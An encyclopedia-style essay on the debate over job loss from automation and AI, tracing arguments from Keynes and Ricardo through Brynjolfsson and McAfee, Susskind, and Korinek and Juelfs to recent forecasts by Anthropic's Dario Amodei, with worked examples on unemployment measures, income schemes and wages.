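# The "future of work" debate: forecasts of job loss from automation, and what they leave unsaid about policy and the good life

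## What the debate is about and how it arose

The "future of work" debate is about whether machines will take over so much paid work that many people can no longer find jobs, and what societies should do if that happens. Economists have done most of the arguing, but technologists, politicians, trade unionists and philosophers have also taken part. The debate is about two centuries old and tends to intensify when growth is weak, as Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) point out in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it has centred on generative AI, software that produces text, computer code and images on request.

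The best-known definition of the debate's central fear comes from the British economist Keynes (1930). In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he warned of a "new disease" called technological unemployment, which arises because our ways of saving labour are "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". Machines nearly always save labour, since that is why people buy them, but by his definition they cause unemployment only if the new uses come too slowly. Keynes thought the trouble would be "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" on the way to a fifteen-hour week. Much of the later argument is about whether he was right to call it temporary.

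### The terms

A task is a unit of work activity, such as checking an invoice or lifting a patient. For its international classification of occupations, the International Labour Office (2007) defined a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are very similar. Machines usually take over individual tasks rather than whole jobs. A program that drafts letters removes part of a secretary's work, but whether secretarial jobs disappear depends on what else secretaries do and how much of it employers want.

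Official statistics define unemployment more narrowly than ordinary speech, in which anyone without a job is unemployed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* defines people as unemployed only if they have no job, could start one, and have actively looked in the previous four weeks (workers waiting for recall from a layoff need not look). Reading job advertisements does not count as actively looking. The employed and the unemployed together make up the labour force. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the labour force, and the labour force participation rate is the labour force as a share of the adult population. Students, retired people and those who have given up looking are outside the labour force, so the unemployment rate excludes them.

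Because the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work as unemployed, it can recover even if the lost jobs are never replaced. A town of 1,000 adults might have 600 people in work and 25 looking for it. The labour force is then 625, the unemployment rate is 4 per cent and the participation rate is 62.5 per cent. If machines eliminate 48 jobs and nothing replaces them, the 48 people at first look for work, which raises the number of unemployed to 73 and the unemployment rate to 11.7 per cent. Suppose that a year later 50 of those 73 have stopped looking. The labour force is now 575, with 552 people employed and 23 unemployed. The unemployment rate is back at 4 per cent, but the participation rate has fallen to 57.5 per cent.

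The Bureau of Labor Statistics still tracks such people by asking those outside the labour force whether they want a job. It classifies as "discouraged workers" those who want one, are available, have searched within about the past year, and have stopped for reasons such as believing there is no work for them. Since the mid-1990s, fewer than one in ten people outside the labour force have typically said they want a job. Participation can also fall because a population is ageing or staying in school longer, so a decline warrants further investigation but does not prove that automation caused it.

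Another measure is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits rather than to owners of capital. It can fall while everyone keeps a job, if output grows faster than pay. Its level depends on what statisticians include. For the second quarter of 2026, the Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America’s Income* puts it at 50.4 per cent of US gross domestic income, against 53 per cent in the official series. That series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), was 1.6 per cent lower in the third quarter than a year before.

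### Earlier waves of alarm

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in Nottingham, Lancashire and Yorkshire. Fear of being replaced was only one of their motives. According to Mokyr and colleagues, the Nottingham men cared more about low wages and working practices, and in Lancashire machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. The Yorkshire wool-croppers, however, did want to slow mechanisation.

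David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, then came round to part of the workers' view. In a chapter added to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, he withdrew his earlier opinion that labour-saving machinery benefited every class. He imagined a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages and makes £2,000 profit. One year the capitalist sets half his men to building a machine. Those men produce no food or other necessaries, so after taking his usual profit he has only £5,500 left for wages the next year. His profit and the value of his capital are unchanged, but the fund that supported his workers has shrunk by more than half. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error". He still opposed discouraging machinery, because real inventions arrive gradually, unlike the sudden one in his example,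 and a country that refused them would drive its capital abroad.

Mass technological unemployment did not follow. Mokyr and colleagues give two main reasons: the machines of the time could replace only a limited range of human activities, and they created demand for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and later for telegraph operators and others in new industries. But some workers had reason to fear the machines. Factories wiped out the handloom weavers and frame knitters quite rapidly after 1815, and general gains were slow to come. By one estimate they cite, British wages rose by less than 30 per cent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s, a period longer than a working life.

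The idea returned during the Depression. In 1935 Ewan Clague, who later headed the Bureau of Labor Statistics, expected machines to keep displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them. By the end of the Korean War in 1953, US unemployment was around 3 per cent.

When unemployment crept up again, people blamed computers. *TIME* magazine ran a story on "The Automation Jobless" in 1961, and the economist Robert Heilbroner, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), warned that machines were acquiring the office worker's skills of sorting, filing and calculating. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American academics and activists, argued that computers joined to self-regulating machines would produce almost unlimited output with less and less labour. Jobs could then no longer be the main way of distributing income, the committee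 said, and it wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. It also argued that official unemployment looked stable at about 5.5 per cent because discouraged people had stopped looking for work, and that more than 8 million Americans wanted jobs, while the statistics showed 4 million.

President Lyndon Johnson appointed the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to look into the matter. Its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, blamed unemployment on weak spending. "The basic fact is that technology eliminates jobs, not work," the commission wrote. It reasoned that unemployment rises when total output grows more slowly than output per worker and the number of workers combined, less any fall in hours. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by 2.4 per cent a year. After 1960, helped by tax cuts and other expansionary policy,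 it grew by a little more than 4.5 per cent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965.

This was about as fair a test as economic history offers, since productivity kept rising while unemployment fell. But it was limited, because Congress had asked only about the next ten years. The commission also took the harm to particular workers seriously enough to recommend a minimum family income and public jobs for people nobody else would hire. *Automation and Job Loss* (2014), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, judged that the commission's "basic fact" held for the 1960s, but economists disagree about whether it will continue to hold.

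Microprocessors prompted a similar scare in Britain in 1978. In 1995 the American writer Jeremy Rifkin published *The End of Work*, in which he cited with approval a union leader's prediction that within thirty years as little as 2 per cent of the world's labour force could produce all the goods people wanted. According to the textbook publisher OpenStax, US labour force participation peaked at just over 67 per cent around the start of 2000 and had fallen to 62.9 per cent by January 2017. This decline has several possible causes and is far smaller than the one Rifkin envisaged. In 2025, when the thirty years ended, US unemployment was under 5 per cent.

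The revival of 2011 to 2014 began during the slow recovery from the financial crisis. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started it with *Race Against the Machine* (2011) and reached a much larger public with *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They worried about people with only ordinary skills, because computers were acquiring those skills very quickly. Between the two books, Oxford researchers estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. By 2019 headline unemployment was at a historic low. In *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves*, the economic historian Robert Skidelsky thought this figure made the job market look better than it was, because many of the people counted as employed had less work and lower pay than they wanted. He did not think robots were the cause yet.

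With generative AI, fears of job loss have shifted to educated office workers, and forecasts differ widely. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* compares two. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The bank Goldman Sachs expected unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjusted. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll of a panel of US economists. With answers weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over ten years, a quarter thought it would not, and fewer than a tenth thought it would.

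People disagree about how reassuring this record is. The MIT economist Autor (2015) notes in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs* that the share of Americans with jobs rose over the twentieth century even as farming fell from 41 per cent of the workforce to 2 per cent. He adds that no economic law guarantees every adult a living. The earlier alarms proved wrong largely because machines could do only some of what people do, and those alarmed about AI think this limit no longer holds.

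### Three questions

People in this debate often fail to address one another's arguments because they are answering different questions. The question that gets the most attention is how much paid work will disappear. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts the answers about AI into three camps. The alarmed, including Amodei, expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within roughly a decade. The patient expect the change to take several decades, because AI systems are still unreliable and organisations are slow to reorganise around a new tool. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known proponents of this view. The excited, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. The camps disagree about how quickly AI will improve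 and spread, and how quickly new jobs will appear. Tawil says they could also prove right in turn, if adoption is slow for some years and then accelerates after a breakthrough.

The grouping is useful, but it covers only this first question and leaves open what form a loss of work would take. According to figures that Mokyr and colleagues cite, annual hours per worker in the rich Western economies fell by about half between 1870 and 1998, and few people regard that as a catastrophe. More people would if the same reduction came through layoffs, with half the workforce out of work and the other half working as much as before.

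Writers also disagree about whether the course of automation is fixed. Many treat it as largely beyond human control, often citing competition. Ricardo feared that capital would go abroad, and a similar argument today is that the United States must spread AI quickly or lose to China. Others reply that firms and governments choose which machines to build and what to use them for. Howard Bowen, who chaired the 1966 commission, took this view in his introduction to its report, writing that "technology is not a vessel into which people are to be poured."

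The last question is whether less work would be bad for people if they still had an income. Skidelsky complains that the debate has only two sides, one promising better jobs and the other predicting none, and that hardly anyone considers whether people might work less and live well. Those who do consider it disagree sharply, and some hold that a job provides purpose and company that money cannot replace.

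The table gives the usual answers of the main positions. They overlap, and a person can hold more than one of them.

| Position | How much paid work will go? | Is that course fixed? | Would less work be bad for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second machine age (Brynjolfsson and McAfee) | Much routine work; people with ordinary skills lose most | The technology is coming, but education and policy can change who gains | Yes, because jobs give more than pay |
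| Paid work will run short | Enough that many who want a job will not find one | Largely, though governments can decide how to share the income | Holders of this view disagree |
| Work changes but does not run out | Many tasks and some occupations, but not work as a whole | Partly; spending, training and policy affect the result | Seldom discussed; shorter hours are fine if everyone shares them |
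| Technology is chosen, not fated | It depends on which machines firms and governments build | No | Usually yes, so build machines that make workers more useful |
| Less work is welcome | A great deal could go, and should | No; it depends on who receives the gains | No, provided people have an income |

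## Brynjolfsson and McAfee's second machine age

Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote *Race Against the Machine* (2011) to explain why American output had recovered from the financial crisis but jobs had not. They thought technology was advancing so fast that workers and companies could not keep up. Many other economists blamed weak spending, and a few, notably Tyler Cowen, thought innovation had stalled. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Brynjolfsson and McAfee kept their diagnosis, added a theory of why digital technology advances so quickly, and proposed government policies in response.

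### Bounty and spread

Brynjolfsson and McAfee use "the first machine age" to mean the Industrial Revolution, when steam engines and later machines multiplied muscle power. They think computers are now doing the same for mental power. A machine that supplies only muscle power needs a person to direct it. A mechanical digger, for example, does the work of many labourers with shovels, but someone has to drive it. Once machines can do some of the directing, the driver's job is at risk too.

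They give three reasons for expecting rapid change. One is that computing power grows exponentially. They borrow an illustration from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which someone puts a grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and doubles the number on each square after that. The piles stay manageable over the first half of the board and become enormous in the second. Brynjolfsson and McAfee count one doubling every eighteen months from 1958 and estimate that computing reached the halfway point in 2006. That year Sony released a games console, at about $500, that was as fast as a $55 million US government supercomputer from the late 1990s.

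Digital goods also cost almost nothing to copy, and any number of people can use them at once. Programmers can build new inventions out of old ones. The navigation app Waze, for example, combined satellite positioning, the phone's data connection and a social network, all of which already existed. Since the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of components, Brynjolfsson and McAfee saw no sign of innovation running out. The driverless car had impressed them most. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had named driving in traffic as a task that would be very hard for computers, but by 2010 Google was testing its cars on public roads.

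Brynjolfsson and McAfee call the good result of digital technology "bounty", meaning more output, more variety and lower prices. They call the bad result "spread", meaning widening gaps in income and wealth. The same product can cause both. Tax software lets millions of people file a return for much less than an accountant would charge, but it also makes its few owners rich while accountants lose their routine work. Because software is so cheap to copy, the best program can serve the whole market and the second best may earn very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected the winners to be people with scarce skills, owners of capital and a small number of superstars.

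Their best-known example is Instagram, which had about fifteen employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012. Kodak, which had once employed 145,300 people, went bankrupt the same year. The comparison is a poor measure of job loss because Instagram's users need phones and a network, and the companies that supply those employ a great many people.

### The great decoupling

Their main evidence is American statistics. For about three decades after the Second World War, productivity (output per hour worked), private employment and median household income rose together. Median household income began to lag in the 1980s. Adjusted for inflation, it peaked at $54,932 in 1999 and had fallen to $50,054 by 2011. Private employment fell behind productivity from the late 1990s. Brynjolfsson and McAfee called this the "great decoupling" and thought technology was its main cause. Productivity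 is an average, so it can rise while the typical worker gains nothing.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee answered the obvious rival explanation, trade with China, by pointing out that manufacturing employment had fallen there too, by about a quarter since 1996, while output rose by 70 per cent. That suggests machines were replacing factory workers everywhere, though it does not show that imports did little harm to American workers. Their choice of dates for comparing incomes also helps their case, because 1999 was near the top of a boom and 2011 came soon after the worst recession since the 1930s. Some of the fall in income was therefore likely to reverse.

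US median household income began rising strongly in 2015, and by 2019 it was well above its 1999 peak. Inflation then pushed it down for a while, and in 2024 it was about where it had been in 2019. Among Americans aged 25 to 54, a group that population ageing affects little, the share with a job rose from about 76 per cent at the start of 2014 to above 80 per cent in early 2020, and it passed 80 per cent again after the pandemic. Productivity grew by little more than 1 per cent a year in the 2010s. So the gap between productivity and both median income and employment did not keep widening as The Second Machine Age had led readers to expect, partly because productivity growth was so weak.

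Brynjolfsson's explanation is that companies have to reorganise before a new technology raises productivity, so the gains arrive years after the investment. He thinks they are now arriving. In an August 2026 interview with the *Washington Post*, quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), he put productivity growth at over 2 per cent and called this the best sustained stretch since the late 1990s. If he is right, the 2010s were a poor test of the decoupling thesis, and a better test has only just begun. The labour share has recently fallen, as the thesis would predict, but a year's decline is too little to confirm it.

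### Racing with the machine

Brynjolfsson and McAfee advise people to race with machines instead of against them, and take their model from chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and computers, and the winners were two American amateurs with three ordinary computers. They beat grandmasters who also had machines, because they were better at managing theirs. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concluded that workers who combine their own strengths with a computer's can stay valuable. The example is weaker now, because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little.

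Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected people to keep an advantage in having new ideas, recognising broad patterns and complex communication. They therefore argued that schools should teach these skills instead of drilling children in what computers already do well. Generative AI has since made progress in all three, which makes it harder to say what schools should teach.

The rest of their near-term programme is about growth. They want better-paid and more accountable teachers, fewer obstacles to starting a company, more public money for research, repairs to roads and bridges, and more skilled immigration. They hope entrepreneurs will find new uses for the people whose old jobs have gone. Mainstream economists would recommend much of this in any decade, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee admit it is modest.

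### Why they want people to keep working

Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider income support for the longer run, when machines might do most of what people now do for pay. They discuss a universal basic income with some sympathy, list its distinguished supporters, and say it may prove necessary in the coming decades. It is not their first choice, because they think people need work as well as money. Work, they write, gives people "self-worth, community, engagement, healthy values, structure, and dignity". They also cite the sociologist William Julius Wilson, who found that a neighbourhood where most people are poor but employed is much better off than one where most are poor and jobless.

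Brynjolfsson and McAfee prefer a negative income tax, an idea that Milton Friedman popularised. The government sets an income threshold and pays people below it a fraction of the shortfall. Suppose the threshold is $20,000 and the fraction is a half. Someone who earns nothing receives $10,000. Someone who earns $8,000 is $12,000 short and receives $6,000. Their total income is $14,000, which is $4,000 more than they would have without working.

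The difference from a basic income is smaller than it sounds. If everyone received $10,000 and paid 50 per cent tax on their first $20,000 of earnings, each of these two people would end up with the same amount as under the other scheme, and the one without a job would still be out of work. So the belief that people need work is not by itself a reason to choose one scheme over the other. It is a better argument for the earned income tax credit, an existing American scheme that tops up low wages and pays nothing to people with no earnings. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wanted to enlarge the credit and extend it to everyone, and to shift taxes away from labour so that hiring people would cost less.

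### Spencer's objections

David Spencer, a political economist at the University of Leeds, complains in *Work in and beyond the Second Machine Age* (2017) that the book contains more "on the power of computers than on the power of capital". Brynjolfsson and McAfee do discuss power, but mostly as something the winners gain from new technology. Spencer thinks power also shapes which technology is used, because employers decide which machines to buy and what to use them for, and they choose the ones that raise profits, whether or not these make the job worse.

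Spencer describes this in Marxist terms as a search for surplus value, the value workers create beyond their wages, but his examples do not depend on that theory. Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace run by Amazon, lets companies outsource small data-processing tasks to people at home. Brynjolfsson and McAfee endorsed such platforms as innovations that raise the value of human labour. Spencer cites research by Birgitta Bergvall-Kåreborn and Debra Howcroft, who found that Mechanical Turk workers did dull, repetitive tasks for well below the minimum wage and without social protection. He also cites scheduling software that cuts idle minutes from the working day, and devices that track the performance of Amazon warehouse staff.

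In *Envisioning the Future of Work*, Spencer (2026) objects that Brynjolfsson and McAfee mention the "pride" warehouse workers take in their jobs but not how those jobs harm them. The omission is serious because Brynjolfsson and McAfee want to preserve work on the grounds that it is good for people, and some of the jobs they would preserve may do little for anyone's dignity. Spencer also points out that employers can use technology to remove the skill from a job. A worker who follows the book's advice and retrains gains little if the employer then redesigns the new job so that anyone can do it.

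Brynjolfsson and McAfee also say little about workers resisting. They advise workers to get an education, but Spencer thinks workers will see little of the bounty unless they organise. He also doubts that automation will spread as relentlessly as Brynjolfsson and McAfee suppose, because a company that can hire cheap labour may not buy the machine. He expects capitalism to keep producing jobs, many of them worse than the old ones. The recovery in American employment after 2014 fits his prediction that jobs will keep appearing, but it doesn't show whether they are worse.

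In his 2026 article, Spencer unfairly writes that Brynjolfsson and McAfee reject a basic income, when they only rank it below other measures. He also says they cite research on "deaths of despair", the rise in American deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol, but Anne Case and Angus Deaton did that research after the book came out.

The charge that Brynjolfsson and McAfee treat technology as fate is also too strong. Spencer makes it, and so does the economist Carlota Perez, who says in *Second machine age or fifth technological revolution part 9* that their recommendations seem to accept whatever technology can do and offer only ways to adapt. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee close the book by denying that technology is destiny. More importantly, near the end they list some ideas they call wild. One is to use taxes, regulation and prizes to steer inventors towards machines that extend what people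 can do and away from machines that replace them. Another is a national fund that would give every citizen a share in the ownership of capital. These proposals are easy to miss because they take up a few lines in a long book and play no part in its main programme. They also do not answer Spencer's complaint about employers, since none of them would give workers a say in how a company uses its machines.

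### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson (2022) develops the idea of steering technology in *The Turing Trap*. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks this set researchers the wrong goal. He distinguishes automation, in which machines imitate people and can replace them, from augmentation, in which machines make people more productive by doing what people cannot. Both raise output per hour, but under automation more of the gains go to the owners of the machines.

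The trap is a loss of power. As long as companies need workers, workers can demand a share of what they produce and have some political influence. Much of that power comes from what they know, because nobody can take the knowledge out of a person's head and sell it. Software makes such knowledge easy to copy and own. A fully automated economy could still share its income widely, but if those in control later decided to stop, the recipients would have no bargaining power and no way to regain it. This is a stronger reason to want people in work than any in the 2014 book, since it would hold even if nobody enjoyed their job.

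Brynjolfsson argues that markets left to themselves will automate too much. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know the task is possible. Managers can replace one task at a time, measure the saving and avoid reorganising the company. When people lose their livelihoods, their families and towns suffer too, and neither researchers nor managers bear the full harm. Here he cites Case and Deaton on deaths of despair.

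He also thinks automation is the less valuable path. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had built machines to do every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had free pots, tunics and carts, and plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods, which required new kinds of work to make. Brynjolfsson says 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

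The same machine, however, can augment one worker and replace another. A program that lets one lawyer do the work of two augments the lawyer who keeps her job. Whether the other keeps hers depends on how much more legal work clients will buy at the lower price. In Brynjolfsson's own example of jet engines, each pilot could carry far more passengers, and airlines employed more pilots only because demand for flights grew even faster. Spencer would object to another of his examples, in which he praises Amazon for reinventing the bookshop instead of replacing cashiers with robots. The benefits Brynjolfsson lists, such as wider choice and round-the-clock service, all go to customers, and he does not mention Amazon's warehouses.

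Brynjolfsson was reassured by a study of 950 occupations, in which he and two colleagues found none where machine learning could do every task. The study predates ChatGPT, and even when it was new it could not show that jobs were safe. If software takes over half the tasks in an office, the employer may keep only half the staff to do the rest.

Brynjolfsson has since grown more confident about the number of jobs, but he maintains his argument about the kind of jobs. Marcus Weldon, who interviewed him in late 2025, gives as a main conclusion that the real economic gains lie in augmenting people (*Erik Brynjolfsson interviewed in Newsweek*, 2025). In April 2026 a student told Brynjolfsson she was afraid she might never find a job, but he did not share her outlook, according to Observer's *The Stanford Economist Studying A.I.’s Jobs Impact Is ‘Mindfully Optimistic’* (2026).

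By August, in the interview that Slashdot quotes, he saw "no sign of economy-wide job destruction" and expected unemployment in 2030 to be within its historical range. He made an exception for young people starting out, based on his payroll study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, and warned that companies that hire no juniors now will lack experienced staff later. He also blamed part of the problem on American taxes, which he said favour capital over labour and so encourage managers to replace workers with machines.

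His forecast for 2030 is easier to meet than it looks, because young people who give up looking for a first job would not count as unemployed.

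## The case that paid work will run short

Brynjolfsson expects unemployment in 2030 to be fairly normal. Other economists and technologists think machines will eventually do so much, so cheaply, that many people will be unable to earn a living by working, even if they search hard for a job or retrain. Some expect this within a few years, others over the course of the century.

### Three premises

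Tawil breaks the argument into three premises: AI will be able to do most of the tasks in many occupations, employers will adopt it quickly, and too few new jobs will appear for the people it replaces. Slow adoption would only delay the shortage of work. If either of the other premises is false, there may be no lasting shortage.

The best evidence that AI can do the tasks comes from tests on realistic office work. For a test called GDPval, OpenAI asked professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience to write tasks typical of their jobs, each about seven hours' work. On 220 of these tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, at least as good as a human professional's 83 per cent of the time. AI did far worse on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that would take a person several days. As of March 2026, the best system matched the human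 standard on about 4 per cent of them. Companies have released stronger models since, but a model that succeeds at well-defined tasks can't necessarily do a whole job.

The case for fast adoption is mainly about cost. An AI system works day and night, and its owner pays no health insurance or payroll tax for it. Top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, so firms have a strong incentive to use AI wherever they can. They would still need experienced people to direct and check the work, so Tawil thinks junior hiring could fall sharply.

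The case depends most on the claim about new jobs. Power looms did most of a weaver's tasks and spread quickly, but mass unemployment did not follow. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant. If customers buy no more than before, three jobs disappear. In the past, shoppers or owners spent the savings on something else, which created jobs for other people. Those who expect work to run short think machines will take the new jobs as well. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the University of Virginia economist Korinek (2024) describes AI as advancing towards mastery of all human cognitive work, "including new tasks that don't even exist yet".

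### Susskind's argument

The Oxford economist Daniel Susskind makes a version of the case in *A World Without Work* (2020) that does not depend on fast adoption. He accepts that earlier alarms were wrong. He says new technology has a substituting force, which takes tasks away from people, and a complementing force, which raises demand for their work at other tasks. The complementing force has been stronger since modern economic growth began. But it helps workers only as long as people are the best choice for the tasks in higher demand. If machines can do those tasks too, the extra spending pays for more work by machines. Output can then keep growing while demand for human work shrinks.

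Susskind expects machines to keep taking over tasks because economists have been wrong about what machines could not do. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed that computers could take over routine tasks, those whose rules a person can spell out. This explained why, from the 1980s, middle-skilled jobs shrank while high- and low-skilled jobs grew. A doctor cannot fully explain how she reaches a diagnosis, and a cleaner cannot fully explain how he handles a wine glass, so both jobs seemed safe from automation.

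Machine learning got around that limit. Researchers at Stanford built a system that judges whether a mark on the skin is cancerous about as accurately as leading dermatologists do. It looks for similarities between the mark and 129,450 earlier cases, rather than following rules supplied by dermatologists. So a machine may be able to do a task even if nobody can explain how to do it. Susskind told the interviewer Andy Fitch that he did not expect artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as wide as a person's, any time soon. He thought a great many narrow systems would be enough for paid work to run short. Today's AI systems are much more general than the ones he was describing, which strengthens his case.

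Susskind's argument is a good reason to distrust any list of things machines will never do. It is a weaker reason to think the substituting force will prevail, because people have kept finding work as that list has shrunk. He claims only that there are good reasons to worry. He expects a gradual decline through the century rather than a "big bang", and he sees technological unemployment as an extreme form of today's inequality. The labour market already pays some people very little, and eventually it would pay some of them nothing. Much of this might never show up in the unemployment rate.

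### How wages could fall below the cost of living

Many economists would reply that there is always work for people who will accept a low enough wage. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) agree in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, but worry about how low that wage could be.

No employer will pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work, so the machine's cost sets a ceiling on the wage. For centuries, workers have responded to a falling ceiling by moving to jobs that no machine could do. Once machines can do every job, workers will no longer have that option, and each improvement in the machines will lower the ceiling further. Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant when machines can do any job for less than it costs to keep a human worker alive.

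They illustrate how long this might take. Suppose the machinery to replace one worker in the hardest job costs $1 billion, subsistence costs $1,000, and the price of the machinery halves every two years. The price would fall to subsistence level in about forty years. The starting figures are invented, and the price may not fall so steadily, but the example shows that even a very high initial price would not protect workers for long if it kept halving.

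Wages can fall this far even if machines can never do every job. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which someone has to switch the machines on every morning. Production would stop without that person, but a second person at the switch would add nothing to output. With millions competing for the job, it would pay almost nothing.

### Comparative advantage

The main objection from economic theory goes back to Ricardo, who showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Each should concentrate on what it does relatively well. By the same reasoning, machines should do the work where their advantage over people is greatest, and people should do the rest.

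Suppose that in an hour a person can write two reports or cook four meals, and a machine can write 40 reports or cook eight meals. The machine is 20 times as fast as the person at writing reports but only twice as fast at cooking. It gives up five reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up half a report. If machine time is scarce, the machine should write and the person should cook.

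So the person has a job, but the pay depends on the price of machine time. If a machine rents for $40 an hour, a machine-cooked meal costs $5, leaving out ingredients. The cook can charge no more than that, and so earns at most $20 an hour. If the rent drops to $4, the machine's meal costs 50 cents and the cook earns at most $2 an hour, though the cook's comparative advantage hasn't changed. The table shows the results for an eight-hour day, assuming the cook eats four such meals a day and pays $40 for housing and energy.

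| | Machine rents for $40 an hour | Machine rents for $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price of a meal | $5 | $0.50 |
| Cook's earnings for the day | $160 | $16 |
| Cost of food | $20 | $2 |
| Cost of housing and energy | $40 | $40 |
| Left over | $100 | –$26 |

Food is cheaper for the cook too, so the fall in earnings does less damage than it first seems to. But housing and energy may not get cheaper, since cheaper machines do not create more land, and running them may take electricity that people need. Korinek and Juelfs likewise argue that labour becomes redundant only if wages fall faster than the cost of subsistence. They think this is likely if machines keep improving relative to people at turning energy and raw materials into goods.

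The objection is much stronger while machines are scarce. If a shortage of chips or electricity limits their number, and there is always more valuable work for them than cooking, the cost of renting them stays high and so does the ceiling on wages. But trade theorists take a country's workers as given and do not usually ask whether they earn enough to live on. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses in 1983. Horses may still have had a comparative advantage at something after the tractor arrived, but farmers would not keep an animal that earned less than its feed cost.

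### Jobs for which people want a person

People might also insist on a human for some work, whatever a machine costs. Korinek and Juelfs call such work "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They doubt that these jobs will support everyone. For that to happen, there would have to be a great many of them, and people would have to be able to tell a human from a machine, prefer the human even when the machine does better, and have enough income to pay.

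Susskind gives examples of people who don't mind whether a human does the work and of people who do. Accountants often told him that clients came for the personal touch, and he replied that they came to get their taxes done. When the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychoanalyst, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But diners at fine restaurants felt cheated when they learned that their coffee came from a capsule machine, although people in blind tests struggle to taste the difference. If customers care that much about who did the work, honest labelling could protect some jobs even after machines match the quality, though it would not help if most customers had lost their own incomes.

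### Why it might be best to phase out work

Korinek and Juelfs then ask how a society should share out work and income if machines produce more and more without human help. They imagine a planner who wants the greatest total well-being, counts everyone equally, and can design institutions from scratch. The planner phases out work, beginning with people who produce little and do not enjoy their jobs.

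Suppose one person produces $100 of goods an hour and another produces $10, and each values an hour of free time as much as $15 of goods. The person who produces $10 should stop working, because her free time is worth more to her than the goods she would make are to anyone. The person who produces $100 should keep working. As machines make everyone richer, an extra $15 of goods matters less, while an hour of free time keeps its value. That hour might come to be worth $50 of goods, and later more than $100, at which point the more productive person should stop too.

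In this ideal arrangement everyone has the same income, so the least productive people are best off, with as many goods as anyone and more free time. It is hard to see why a surgeon would keep working on those terms, but Korinek and Juelfs are describing the best conceivable outcome, not a scheme a government could run now. Still, the result seriously challenges welfare systems that push people with low productivity into work. It also depends entirely on people receiving an income from a source other than work. Without one, falling wages would mean what they call "mass misery".

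Korinek and Juelfs make an exception for people who get enough company, structure or meaning from their jobs. Such people should keep working, they argue, even if they produce nothing of use. Korinek and Juelfs suspect that most people are not in this position, and cite a Gallup survey in which nearly 85 per cent of employees worldwide, and 65 per cent in the United States, were not engaged at work. They take this to suggest that these employees would give up their jobs for a payment smaller than their wages. That is a lot to infer from the survey, since a bored employee may still value the company and the routine, and may not realise how much until after leaving.

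### Amodei's forecast and the reply from within Anthropic

None of these economists commits to a date, but Dario Amodei has come close. In May 2025 he said that heavy white-collar job losses and unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent could come in one to five years. The earliest of those dates has passed, and the last is May 2030. Because he said only that this could happen, low unemployment in 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong, but it would count heavily against his forecast.

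His emphasis has since shifted. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that if AI kept improving at the same rate, it would be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He also called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people with very low wages or no job, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026).

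In May Amodei sounded calmer. At a press briefing that Fortune (2026) covered, he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power. If AI does 90 per cent of a job, he said, the remaining 10 per cent can expand to fill people's time and make them ten times as productive. But for everyone to keep their jobs, customers would have to want about ten times as much of what these workers produce.

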